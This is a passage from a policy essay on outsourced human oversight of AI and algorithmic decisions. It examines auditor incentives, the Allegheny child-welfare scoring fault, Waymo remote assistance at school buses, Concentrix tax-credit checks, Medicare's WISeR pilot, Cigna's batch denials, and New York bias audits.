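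High penalties are risky when the measure is uncertain, because an auditor who could lose €100,000 over an honest disagreement might refuse the work or report every doubtful case as a fault. It would be fairer to reserve the largest penalties for clear misconduct, such as reporting tests that never took place. The access logs could help to establish this, for example if an auditor reported 1,000 tests but the logs record only 60 prompts to the model.

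Random assignment requires enough suitable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they all took the same kinds of readings. Many firms could probably review benefits claims after some training, but far fewer could examine the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn about a client. An auditor appointed for a non-renewable three-year term would have time to understand the system and no need to please the client to keep the contract.

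## Can outsiders recognise a failure without knowing the operation?

Even an auditor with no reason to lie can report only the faults they recognise. Recognising faults in an AI system's decisions about claims, children or traffic takes several kinds of knowledge, and an outsider may have a lot of one kind but lack another.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Technical knowledge is an understanding of how the AI works, including what data it uses and how its software can fail. Subject knowledge is an understanding of what the AI decides on, such as benefits law or child protection. Operational context is local knowledge, such as which claimants live in a shelter. At the benefits office, they would reveal different faults:

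| Knowledge | A fault it could reveal | How someone would notice | How a contractor gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A database query fails, and the model reads missing incomes as zero | Comparing the model's inputs with the stored records | Mostly from work for other clients, plus access to this system |
| Subject | The model counts a disability grant as income, though the rules exclude it | Checking the claim against the rules | By hiring or training people who know the rules |
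| Operational context | The model treats a shelter resident's blank address as a sign of fraud | Knowing the shelter, or knowing whom to phone | From the client's staff and files |

A reviewer who reads one claim at a time would probably miss the failed query, because many claimants really have no income. An engineer could find it quickly by counting the claims that show zero income. But the same engineer could examine the disability grant without realising that the model should have ignored it.

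Technical knowledge is the easiest of these for a contractor to carry from one client to the next, while operational context hardly carries over. An office that hires a contractor may therefore get better at finding software faults but worse at noticing when a decision makes no sense for a particular person.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to examine whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. It studies workers at the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate.

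In August 2016, the county gave these workers a tool that predicted whether the authorities would later remove each child from home and whether someone would call about the child again. It used records such as earlier contact with child welfare and criminal history. The worker saw one score from 1 to 20, which was the highest for any child in the case. If a child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the screen also displayed a "mandatory" label, and the worker could decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

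Some database queries were later found to have returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the tool had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's record did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. Deliberately giving workers false scores in an experiment would have been unethical.

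The researchers analysed 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out cases the county had to investigate by law and cases already under investigation, because workers had no choice to make in those.

The workers clearly used the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after its launch, but their selection changed. Among cases whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

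However, they were somewhat more likely to reject the tool's label when it was wrong, even though rejecting any label meant going to a supervisor. They sent 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

The hotline workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. The hotline workers had apparently noticed real problems that the score had missed.

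De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why this happened, but they think it helped that the workers had information besides the score. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history even though the fault had corrupted the score. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool existed.

The workers corrected many decisions, apparently without discovering the fault behind them. They saw only a score, with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the figures used to calculate the score. But the workers might also have trusted those figures and stopped opening the records. They could tell from subject knowledge and context that a particular family's score was wrong, but they would have needed technical knowledge, or at least a view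 of the inputs, to find out why.

Except among the highest scores, the workers showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. That is less encouraging for the benefits office, which wants reviewers to catch innocent claims that the model has rated as too risky. Even in Allegheny, the workers went along with more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels. Some of those decisions were probably right, because a child whose correct score was 17 might still have needed a visit.

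De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured errors against the tool's own corrected score, which could be wrong about a child. They knew the outcomes only for families that were investigated, so the results would leave out any child in danger whom both the tool and the worker missed. The data are from 2016 and 2017, when the tool was a statistical model that produced a single number. A reviewer may find it harder to doubt a current AI system that gives fluent reasons for its answer.

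### Would a contractor have noticed?

The study did not compare the hotline's workers with outside reviewers, but it suggests that a contractor would need independent evidence beyond the score and its main factors. If a reviewer sees only those and the factors are wrong, nothing on the screen will contradict them. Access to the full records would remove much of this disadvantage, and a contract can require it.

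Experience is harder to provide. The hotline workers had done the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started after the tool's launch would do as well. Reviewers at a firm hired to oversee an existing AI system are usually like those later recruits. They may never have decided a case without seeing the model's answer first, so they may not know what they would have thought on their own.

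The hotline workers caught scores that were too low because they also saw cases the tool rated as low risk. A contractor who receives only the cases a model flags can't find the ones it should have flagged, however much the contractor knows. At the benefits office, the firm could cancel wrong flags but would never see an overpayment the model had missed.

### A remote agent and a school bus

Companies that run driverless vehicles use remote assistance, in which people in distant offices advise a vehicle's software in confusing situations. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses its own employees in Texas and Pennsylvania, including former vehicle operators it has retrained for the job (Aurora, 2026). Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has agents in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.

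One of the Michigan agents gave a wrong answer on 12 January 2026. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the side of the bus to stop traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

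An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The question put to the agent required little local knowledge, so an outsider's ignorance of local conditions probably doesn't explain the error. Someone who had never been to Austin could have answered it from a clear picture. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, so being on the street did not guarantee the right decision, although those drivers may have seen the signals and ignored them.

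The case shows how much a remote reviewer depends on the information the system sends. The hotline workers in Allegheny could consult records that the fault had not affected. An agent hundreds of miles from the car cannot see the scene directly and has only seconds to find other evidence. If the picture is unclear, the useful answer is "I can't tell", and the car should stay where it is until someone can.

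### Advice and control

Waymo maintains that its agents advise and do not drive. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend, and states that the software does not rely solely on the agent's answer and controls the vehicle at all times. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software can reject the advice.

The agents could not steer the cars themselves, but that made little difference in Austin. The car had already stopped, and it moved off after the agent answered. The software could have rejected the answer but did not. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' remote assistance, argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

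In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety practices, argues that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver, even without an accelerator. On this view, a Waymo car that requests help might drop for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, where the system does all the driving within set limits, to Level 2, where a person has to supervise it. That classification could matter a great deal for legal liability. For oversight, it matters more that the remote agent's answer could change what the car did, so the agent needed good enough information to answer correctly.

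Waymo's agents also do not watch the cars continuously and can help only when the software requests it. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, which gives the agents a chance to catch some errors the software would have missed. But if the software misjudges a scene and sends no question, no agent sees it.

About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the agents are in the Philippines. The cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent is on duty. Most of those trips may need no help, but an agent who answers one car and then returns to a general pool has little chance to get to know any particular street.

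Markey's office objects that the agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules. If that training is good, it could be more useful than a licence, which shows only that someone once passed a test of general rules. The office also points out that messages take about 250 milliseconds each way for the overseas agents, compared with 150 for agents in the US. That difference hardly matters when a car is standing still, waiting for an answer. The agent who answered "No" was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against the overseas staff.

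In 2025, TÜV SÜD, an outside certification company, spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit covered training and procedures, but not how often agents misread a scene.

### What Waymo's engineers could see

Remote agents were unlikely to find the cause of an earlier series of school-bus failures. Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

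Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why more cars were passing school buses. They updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

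Recognising the failure took no technical knowledge, and Austin's school district reported several of the incidents to the authorities. Someone who watched one car pull away could see that it had broken the law, but not why. The engineers had records from the whole fleet and knew what they had changed in August. A contractor would have needed both to reach the same conclusion about the cause.

Waymo's update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six.

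Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. The query concerns Waymo's software, so it is not a finding that the remote agents were at fault.

### Who employs the agents

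Waymo told Markey that it oversees its agents in the Philippines "through vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision", which suggests that contractors employ them. The company did not say who employs the agents in Michigan.

Some of those jobs may be outsourced too, though the evidence is slight. TaskUs' *Autonomous Vehicle Support Specialist*, a job advertisement from an outsourcing firm, describes work as a "Fleet Response Specialist" in Novi, and "fleet response" is also Waymo's name for its remote help. The advertisement does not establish who employed the agent in the Austin case, and that does not seem to be public. The case is therefore evidence about overseeing an AI system from a distance, and is equally relevant whether or not the agent was a Waymo employee.

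The industry could provide a comparison between employees and contractors, since Aurora employs its own agents and Waymo uses vendors for at least some of its agents. However, all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents step in. Waymo also declined to give details of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, saying they were confidential. Without the number of requests and wrong answers, outsiders cannot calculate either group's error rate. Axios reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

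Waymo could run a fairer test itself. It already trains agents with recordings of real events, so it could give the same 200 scenes to employees and vendors' staff with similar training and experience. If it also gave them to people who drive in the city where the scenes were recorded, it could see how much local knowledge helps. That knowledge might make no difference in a scene with a school bus but a large one in a scene with a confusing temporary diversion.

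### Contractors who rate AI answers

Contractors also judge AI outputs while a model is still in training. A developer might show a contractor, often called a rater, two answers to the same question, record which one the rater prefers, and use many such choices to adjust the model. Raters can catch a bad answer before the public sees anything like it, but a rater who prefers the wrong answer makes the model more likely to give answers like it.

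Raters often need subject knowledge, and many apparently have too little. For the Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union's Alphabet branch and the organisation TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the US and conducted 15 interviews. The workers train and test AI for large technology companies but mostly work for contractors. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained to do. Among those given time estimates for their tasks, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the work accurately.

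These figures are a reason to worry about quality, but they do not measure it. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, and a person can feel badly trained and still choose the better answer. Measuring how much quality suffers would take a different kind of study, such as one comparing raters' mistakes on familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

Hiring more raters does not always make up for a lack of knowledge. Suppose five people compare the same two answers independently, and the developer accepts the majority's choice. If each person has a 70% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if the wrong answer sounds convincing to anyone who doesn't know the subject, each person's chance might fall to 40%. The majority would then be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. The five raters may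 also agree often, and the developer could mistake this for reliability.

The developer can hire people who know the subject, such as a pharmacist to rate answers about medicines. Waymo's system sends each request only to an agent certified for that type of task, and a developer could assign its rating work similarly. This would cost more, because specialists charge more than the survey's median wage of $15 an hour.

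Even a pharmacist rating a model's answers would lack operational context, such as who will ask the question and what other medicines that person takes. Recommending ibuprofen for a headache may be good advice for most people but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. Better ratings can train a model to ask about other medicines, but somebody still has to check how the model behaves in the clinic or pharmacy that uses it.

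### Teaching an outsider the operation

A lack of local knowledge can make a contractor seem better than it is. Suppose 80 of the benefits office's 300 wrong flags each week depend on local circumstances, as the blank address does, and the firm's reviewers catch 90% of the other 220 but only 10% of these 80. They would catch 206 and miss 94.

The office might not find this out from planted errors. If it planted only software faults and misread rules, the reviewers would catch about 90% of them, and the office would conclude that the reviewers missed about 30 wrong flags a week. For a realistic estimate, caseworkers would need to write some of the test cases, based on misunderstandings they had seen.

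Caseworkers could also train the reviewers. Suppose each of the firm's ten reviewers spends a week with them, and this raises the reviewers' catch rate on local cases from 10% to 60%. They would catch 40 more wrong flags every week. The training would take 400 hours of the reviewers' time, the same as one week of reviewing under the strong contract, plus the caseworkers' time. The office would have to repeat the training whenever the firm replaced its reviewers, so it might reasonably ask the firm to keep the same people.

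The hotline study suggests a way to use that week. Reviewers could decide old claims from the full file, without a score, and then discuss any they got wrong with a caseworker. This would give them some practice judging claims before they learned to expect an answer from the model. The office could include claims the model had not flagged, so that reviewers also learned what it tends to miss.

Local knowledge goes out of date when a shelter opens or a form changes, so reviewers would still need someone to phone. Familiarity can also make people less critical. Factory auditors, for example, reported fewer violations when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before. If the firm keeps the same reviewers for years, the office could have newcomers recheck some of their files and ask a caseworker to settle any disagreements.

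## Do time limits and payment targets turn review into box-ticking?

Even reviewers who know an operation well need time to read the files. The number of reviewers and the time a proper check takes limit how many wrong decisions they can find. A contract sets that limit, sometimes explicitly and sometimes indirectly through the fee.

### How workload limits what reviewers can find

Suppose the benefits office can afford only three reviewers for its 1,200 weekly flags. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Together they have 120 hours a week. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can check 360 flags, or 30% of the total. If they choose those flags at random, they would check about 90 of the 300 wrong ones. If they catch 75% of the wrong flags they check, they would find about 68. Better training might raise that number, but even perfect reviewers would find only about 90.

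More generally, suppose R reviewers each have M minutes, there are C cases with E errors among them, and a proper check takes t minutes and catches a share d of the errors. If there is not enough time for every case, the expected number of errors found is:

E × d × RM/(Ct)

The share of errors that reviewers find equals the share of cases they have time to review. If the number of cases doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, they find half as large a share of the errors, however hard they work.

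The reviewers could instead spend six minutes on each of the 1,200 flags. That would be better if a six-minute check caught more than 22.5% of the wrong flags. It might do so for faults visible on the screen, but probably not for those that take a phone call to discover. The reviewers could also spend one minute sorting each flag, which would leave time for 300 full checks. If sorting produced a group of 300 with 160 wrong flags, they would find about 120 of them. But a reviewer who sorts by what the screen shows will probably sort the case with the blank address incorrectly.

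The fee can limit how long reviewers spend on each flag, even when the contract requires more time. Suppose the contract requires 20 minutes per flag and pays €5 for each, while a reviewer costs the firm €30 an hour. A 20-minute check costs the firm €10, so it loses €5 on each one. It breaks even at ten minutes and makes a profit only below that. The office could calculate this limit before signing by dividing the fee by a reviewer's likely hourly cost.

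A firm paid per case has a reason to hurry but no reason to prefer one answer, while a firm paid a commission on the money saved also has a reason to prefer answers that save more.

### Concentrix and the tax-credit claims

In 2014, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, hired the firm Concentrix to check claims for tax credits, a benefit for low-income families. HMRC used data analysis to pick out claims that might be wrong. Concentrix then ran its own analysis and wrote to the claimants it still suspected, for example because a joint bank account might point to an undeclared partner. Claimants had 30 days to send evidence, and Concentrix's staff decided whether to change or stop their payments. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) describes how the arrangement worked and why it ended.

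Concentrix at first earned 3.9% of the money its work saved, with a higher rate if savings passed certain thresholds. HMRC recognised that the firm might pursue profit at claimants' expense, so it checked a sample of decisions each month and cut the commission in proportion to the share that failed. Concentrix was also supposed to earn nothing from a decision that a later review reversed.

Concentrix selected 948,000 cases and changed or stopped payments in 108,000 of them. By December 2016, 42,000 of those decisions had gone through reconsideration, the first stage of challenge. Claimants had won 35,000, which is 85% of the reconsidered decisions and 32% of all the decisions to change or stop payments. Neither percentage is an error rate, because claimants could send new evidence, so some of the overturned decisions may have been reasonable when they were made, and other people may have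 lost money wrongly and never challenged it.

Under the contract, Concentrix reconsidered its own decisions. The Social Security Advisory Committee, which advises the government on benefits, warned that this gave Concentrix staff a reason not to reverse them. Yet claimants won around 70% of the reconsiderations from 2015, so the incentive did not prevent reversals. The incentive may still have encouraged staff to stop payments too readily, though the figures can't show whether it did.

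Concentrix had far too little capacity for the 2016 renewals, when claimants had to confirm their circumstances for the new year. It opened 324,000 investigations and planned to close up to 30,000 a week at the peak, but between May and July it closed an average of 6,200 a week. At that rate, closing them all would have taken a year. By the end of August, it held more than 129,000 cases in which it had not dealt with claimants' evidence within 30 days.

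In one week of August, Concentrix received 48,000 calls from worried claimants, six times its forecast, and left 19,000 unanswered. A computer failure had also locked its staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours. As a result, some people could not reach the firm that had stopped their money. Concentrix told MPs that claimants who later got their payments back had gone six to eight weeks without them. HMRC did not record how long they waited.

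HMRC had also cut its own staff on the contract from 120 to 42 between August 2015 and September 2016. The cuts included 45 specialists who had helped Concentrix's employees learn HMRC's procedures. HMRC had planned to withdraw them, but their departure left Concentrix with less access to people who knew the work during its busiest period.

The monthly quality checks might not have revealed the harm, because they tested whether staff had followed HMRC's procedures, such as sending the right letters and calculating the award correctly from the evidence. A decision to stop payments to someone who had never received the letter could presumably pass. Even so, Concentrix met the 97% quality target in only one month.

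Concentrix complained in 2015 that the contract was unprofitable, and HMRC raised the commission to 11%. Concentrix said it still lost £20.5 million. Its commission came to £23.1 million, or about £30 for each of the 766,000 cases it did not return unfinished. HMRC estimated that it saved £193 million after counting the cost of diverting its own staff. That was several times the £32.5 million it paid Concentrix but far below the £1 billion it had hoped to save.

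HMRC said the unanswered calls in August 2016 were its main reason for not extending the contract, and the two sides ended it that November. In the settlement, HMRC agreed not to reduce its payments for decisions that were reversed on reconsideration, so the penalty for wrong decisions was weaker than the contract specified.

The commission can't fully explain these failures. In a 2013 trial, HMRC paid another firm, Transactis, a fixed fee for similar work. Transactis got only 70% of its decisions right, and the company that handled its phone lines answered 68% of calls. A fixed fee removes one reason to stop payments wrongly, but it doesn't guarantee enough trained people to do the job.

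### Contracted review in American health insurance

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before the insurer will cover a treatment. Many insurers hire technology firms to make these decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. These plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

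Some review firms earn more when insurers spend less. ProPublica's *"Not Medically Necessary"* (2024) reported on EviCore, a review company owned by the insurer Cigna that also works for many of Cigna's competitors. Some of its contracts let it profit when spending on care fell. EviCore could also adjust an algorithm to approve fewer requests automatically and send more to its clinicians, which tended to increase refusals. Even if the clinicians read every file properly, the company would still influence the result by choosing which files they read.

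Medicare reimburses the regional contractors that process its ordinary claims for the cost of their reviews, but Recovery Audit Contractors, which look for improper payments, keep a share of what they recover. The consultancy PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* notes that critics call these auditors "bounty hunters". The auditors review claims after payment, so their mistakes generally cost a hospital or doctor money, whereas a mistake in prior authorization can prevent a patient from getting treatment.

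### WISeR: paid by the refusal

In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year trial that pays companies a share of the savings from prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. Six technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI. If a doctor does not ask for approval, the claim goes through review before Medicare pays.

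The software cannot refuse a request on its own. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a suitably licensed clinician must confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. The same company provides both the AI system and its human oversight. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

When a company refuses a service, it earns a percentage of Medicare's average spending on that service in the region, unless a resubmission or appeal reverses the refusal. The American Hospital Association puts the percentage at 10–20%, according to the healthcare finance association HFMA. The company earns nothing for approvals and gets at most one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and reduces the pay of companies that are inaccurate or slow.

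A low quality score lowers a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Suppose, using invented numbers and leaving out a further discount that CMS applies, that a service costs $2,000 and the company receives 15% of that for refusing it. The company earns $300 if the refusal stands, or $270 with the largest reduction for poor quality. If doctors and patients get half of the wrong refusals reversed, the company still earns an average of $135 per wrong refusal at that reduced rate, before the cost of handling challenges.

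The company also saves money if its clinicians hurry. At $150 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $50 and a two-minute review costs $5. CMS's description of the clinician's role sets no minimum review time. The agency's power to withhold all payment or expel a company is a stronger deterrent than the quality score, but only if its audits find the refusals that were wrong.

### WISeR's first results

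Early evidence shows more about delays than about whether the clinicians' decisions were right. CMS expected answers within three days, but one request waited 83 days. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous", while health officials argued that prior authorization helps reduce fraud and contain costs. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks.

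EFF found in the records that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. That is a reason to examine its decisions, but a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong, especially since CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused.

Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was. This protected patients from wrong refusals but meant no requests would be reviewed until then.

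CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The agency told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and questioned Virtix about its pattern of denials. It threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments over a late online portal. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had sent no decision letters, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected the clinicians' reviews.

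Most of these faults were easy to see from outside. People complain within days if a letter is missing or a portal doesn't open. But when a clinician approves the AI's refusals without reading the files, the letters still look complete and arrive on time. To detect this, CMS would have to have other clinicians review a sample of the files and compare their decisions with the original ones.

The public has little information to judge by. According to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, two of the companies referred questions about the trial's data to CMS. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. CMS keeps some control because it still writes the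 coverage rules and hears about complaints, but it has given the first decision to firms that profit from one of the two possible answers.

The first study of WISeR's effects compared use of the targeted services in the six states with use in the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% over six months, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had considered for WISeR but left out did not change significantly, so the new reviews probably caused the fall.

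The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the companies may have sorted out their early problems. The researchers could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it, so the 15% drop could be a success if those injections were useless or a serious failure if they would have relieved pain.

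### Cigna's own doctors

An insurer's employees can review just as superficially. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described PxDx, a system that compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover a particular test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to one of Cigna's own doctors to be refused. The doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

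At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. The timing alone is enough to show that the doctors could not have read the files. A client could use the same calculation to detect a contractor whose reviewers don't read the files, if it can see when they open and close each case.

Cigna responded that the system sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with a bill. Because PxDx was a simple matching system, many of its refusals may have followed Cigna's coverage policy correctly. But the purpose of having a doctor review them is to catch the exceptions, and these doctors could not notice them.

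Like the clinicians in WISeR, Cigna's doctors had the qualifications and the authority to overrule the software, but Cigna saved money when they did not. Other insurers have faced similar complaints. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of blanket, AI-assisted denials have increased, particularly in Medicare Advantage plans, and have led to lawsuits and congressional investigations.

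### When the human reviewer uses AI

A client that pays for human review may get an AI system's opinion instead. Some of the best evidence comes from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents or dollars each. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical research abstracts. They trained a detector to recognise AI-written summaries and recorded the workers' keystrokes to see who had pasted text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used AI.

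*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a larger follow-up by the same researchers and others, put AI use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut that by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other, and summaries by workers asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information.

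*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) is more recent and points to a similar level, with about a third of survey participants on another platform admitting that they used AI to help write answers. Some people may not have admitted it, and AI tools have become better and easier to use since these studies collected their data.

Writing a summary is a different job from reviewing a decision. A lazy reviewer who only has to click "confirm" doesn't need AI, because clicking is faster than using any chatbot. But clients often ask for written reasons as proof that somebody has thought about the case, and AI can write plausible reasons for any decision in seconds, so this safeguard now takes almost no effort to fake. Better-paid contractors are also tempted to use AI, as Deloitte's report containing AI errors showed.

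The damage depends on which AI system the reviewers use. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers catch 70% of wrong flags when they read the files themselves, but a third of the time they paste the file into a chatbot that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the risk model and catches only 10%. Their overall catch rate falls to 50%, so they find 150 of 300 wrong flags instead of 210. If the chatbot catches 90% instead, their overall rate rises to about 77%, and the office would benefit from encouraging them to use it.

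Either way, the office needs to know whether reviewers are using AI tools. A claimant's secret address should not end up in a public chatbot, and an office that believes it has two independent checks may have one AI system confirming another's decision. A ban is hard to enforce, since a reviewer at home can read from one screen and type on another. The contract could instead state which tools reviewers may use, keep the files inside a secure system, and require reviewers to record their own decision before they see any AI advice.

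Planted errors would still measure how many faults get through, whether a person or a chatbot does the review. They would not show whether a person made the decision, which matters where the law requires meaningful human involvement. A firm that replaced its reviewers with software might pass every accuracy test while the office unknowingly made automated decisions.

### What the cases can show about contracting

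None of these cases compares contractors with employees who reviewed the same files on the same terms. Most also became known because something went wrong, and auditors and journalists have less reason to investigate a contract that works. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often contracted review fails.

The cases show that keeping review in-house is not enough to prevent box-ticking. Cigna's doctors were employees. HMRC was working without Concentrix when it later matched its Child Benefit records against travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* found that HMRC had too little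 governance and had not considered the effect on claimants, though it began improving the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging.

The effect of the payment terms is harder to judge. Concentrix worked on commission while it had too few staff and a failing computer system. WISeR introduced prior authorization, new software and payment per refusal in the same month. The pollution audits in Gujarat are better evidence that payment changes what contractors report, because the researchers assigned the payment terms at random.

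CMS could run a similar test by varying the payment terms within each company, since six companies are too few to learn much by paying three one way and three another. It would pay a share of savings for some randomly chosen services and the cost of the review for the rest. Independent clinicians would then recheck a sample of approvals and refusals without knowing the original decision or how the company was paid. If CMS also gave some of the files to its own salaried clinicians, with the same time for each file, it could measure the effect of contracting separately from the effect of the fee.

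Contracting did make one clear difference, which was that HMRC could end the arrangement because it still had staff who knew how to check tax-credit claims. An average of 670 staff a week worked through the 181,000 cases that Concentrix returned, and HMRC decided not to hire another firm. A year earlier, when Concentrix questioned whether the contract was worth continuing, HMRC nearly tripled the basic commission rate to keep it going. A client with no trained staff of its own would have had to pay whatever the contractor asked or stop checking.

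## What outside audits of AI systems have found and missed

HMRC learned that Concentrix was failing partly because thousands of claimants called to complain. A poor audit draws fewer complaints, since the people it should protect seldom read it and the company that paid for it may be satisfied. Somebody therefore has to check audits of AI systems to find out what they miss. Researchers and public bodies have done this in New York City and the European Union, where companies must publish their audits by law.

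### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to select or score people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores candidates, the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

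American regulators generally follow a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

The audit leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A similar audit of the benefits office's model would compare men with women but would not count people without an address.

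In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About one report in six used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little real data. Some auditors filled in the applicants' scores with random numbers, which come out roughly equal for every group regardless of how the tool would have scored real people.

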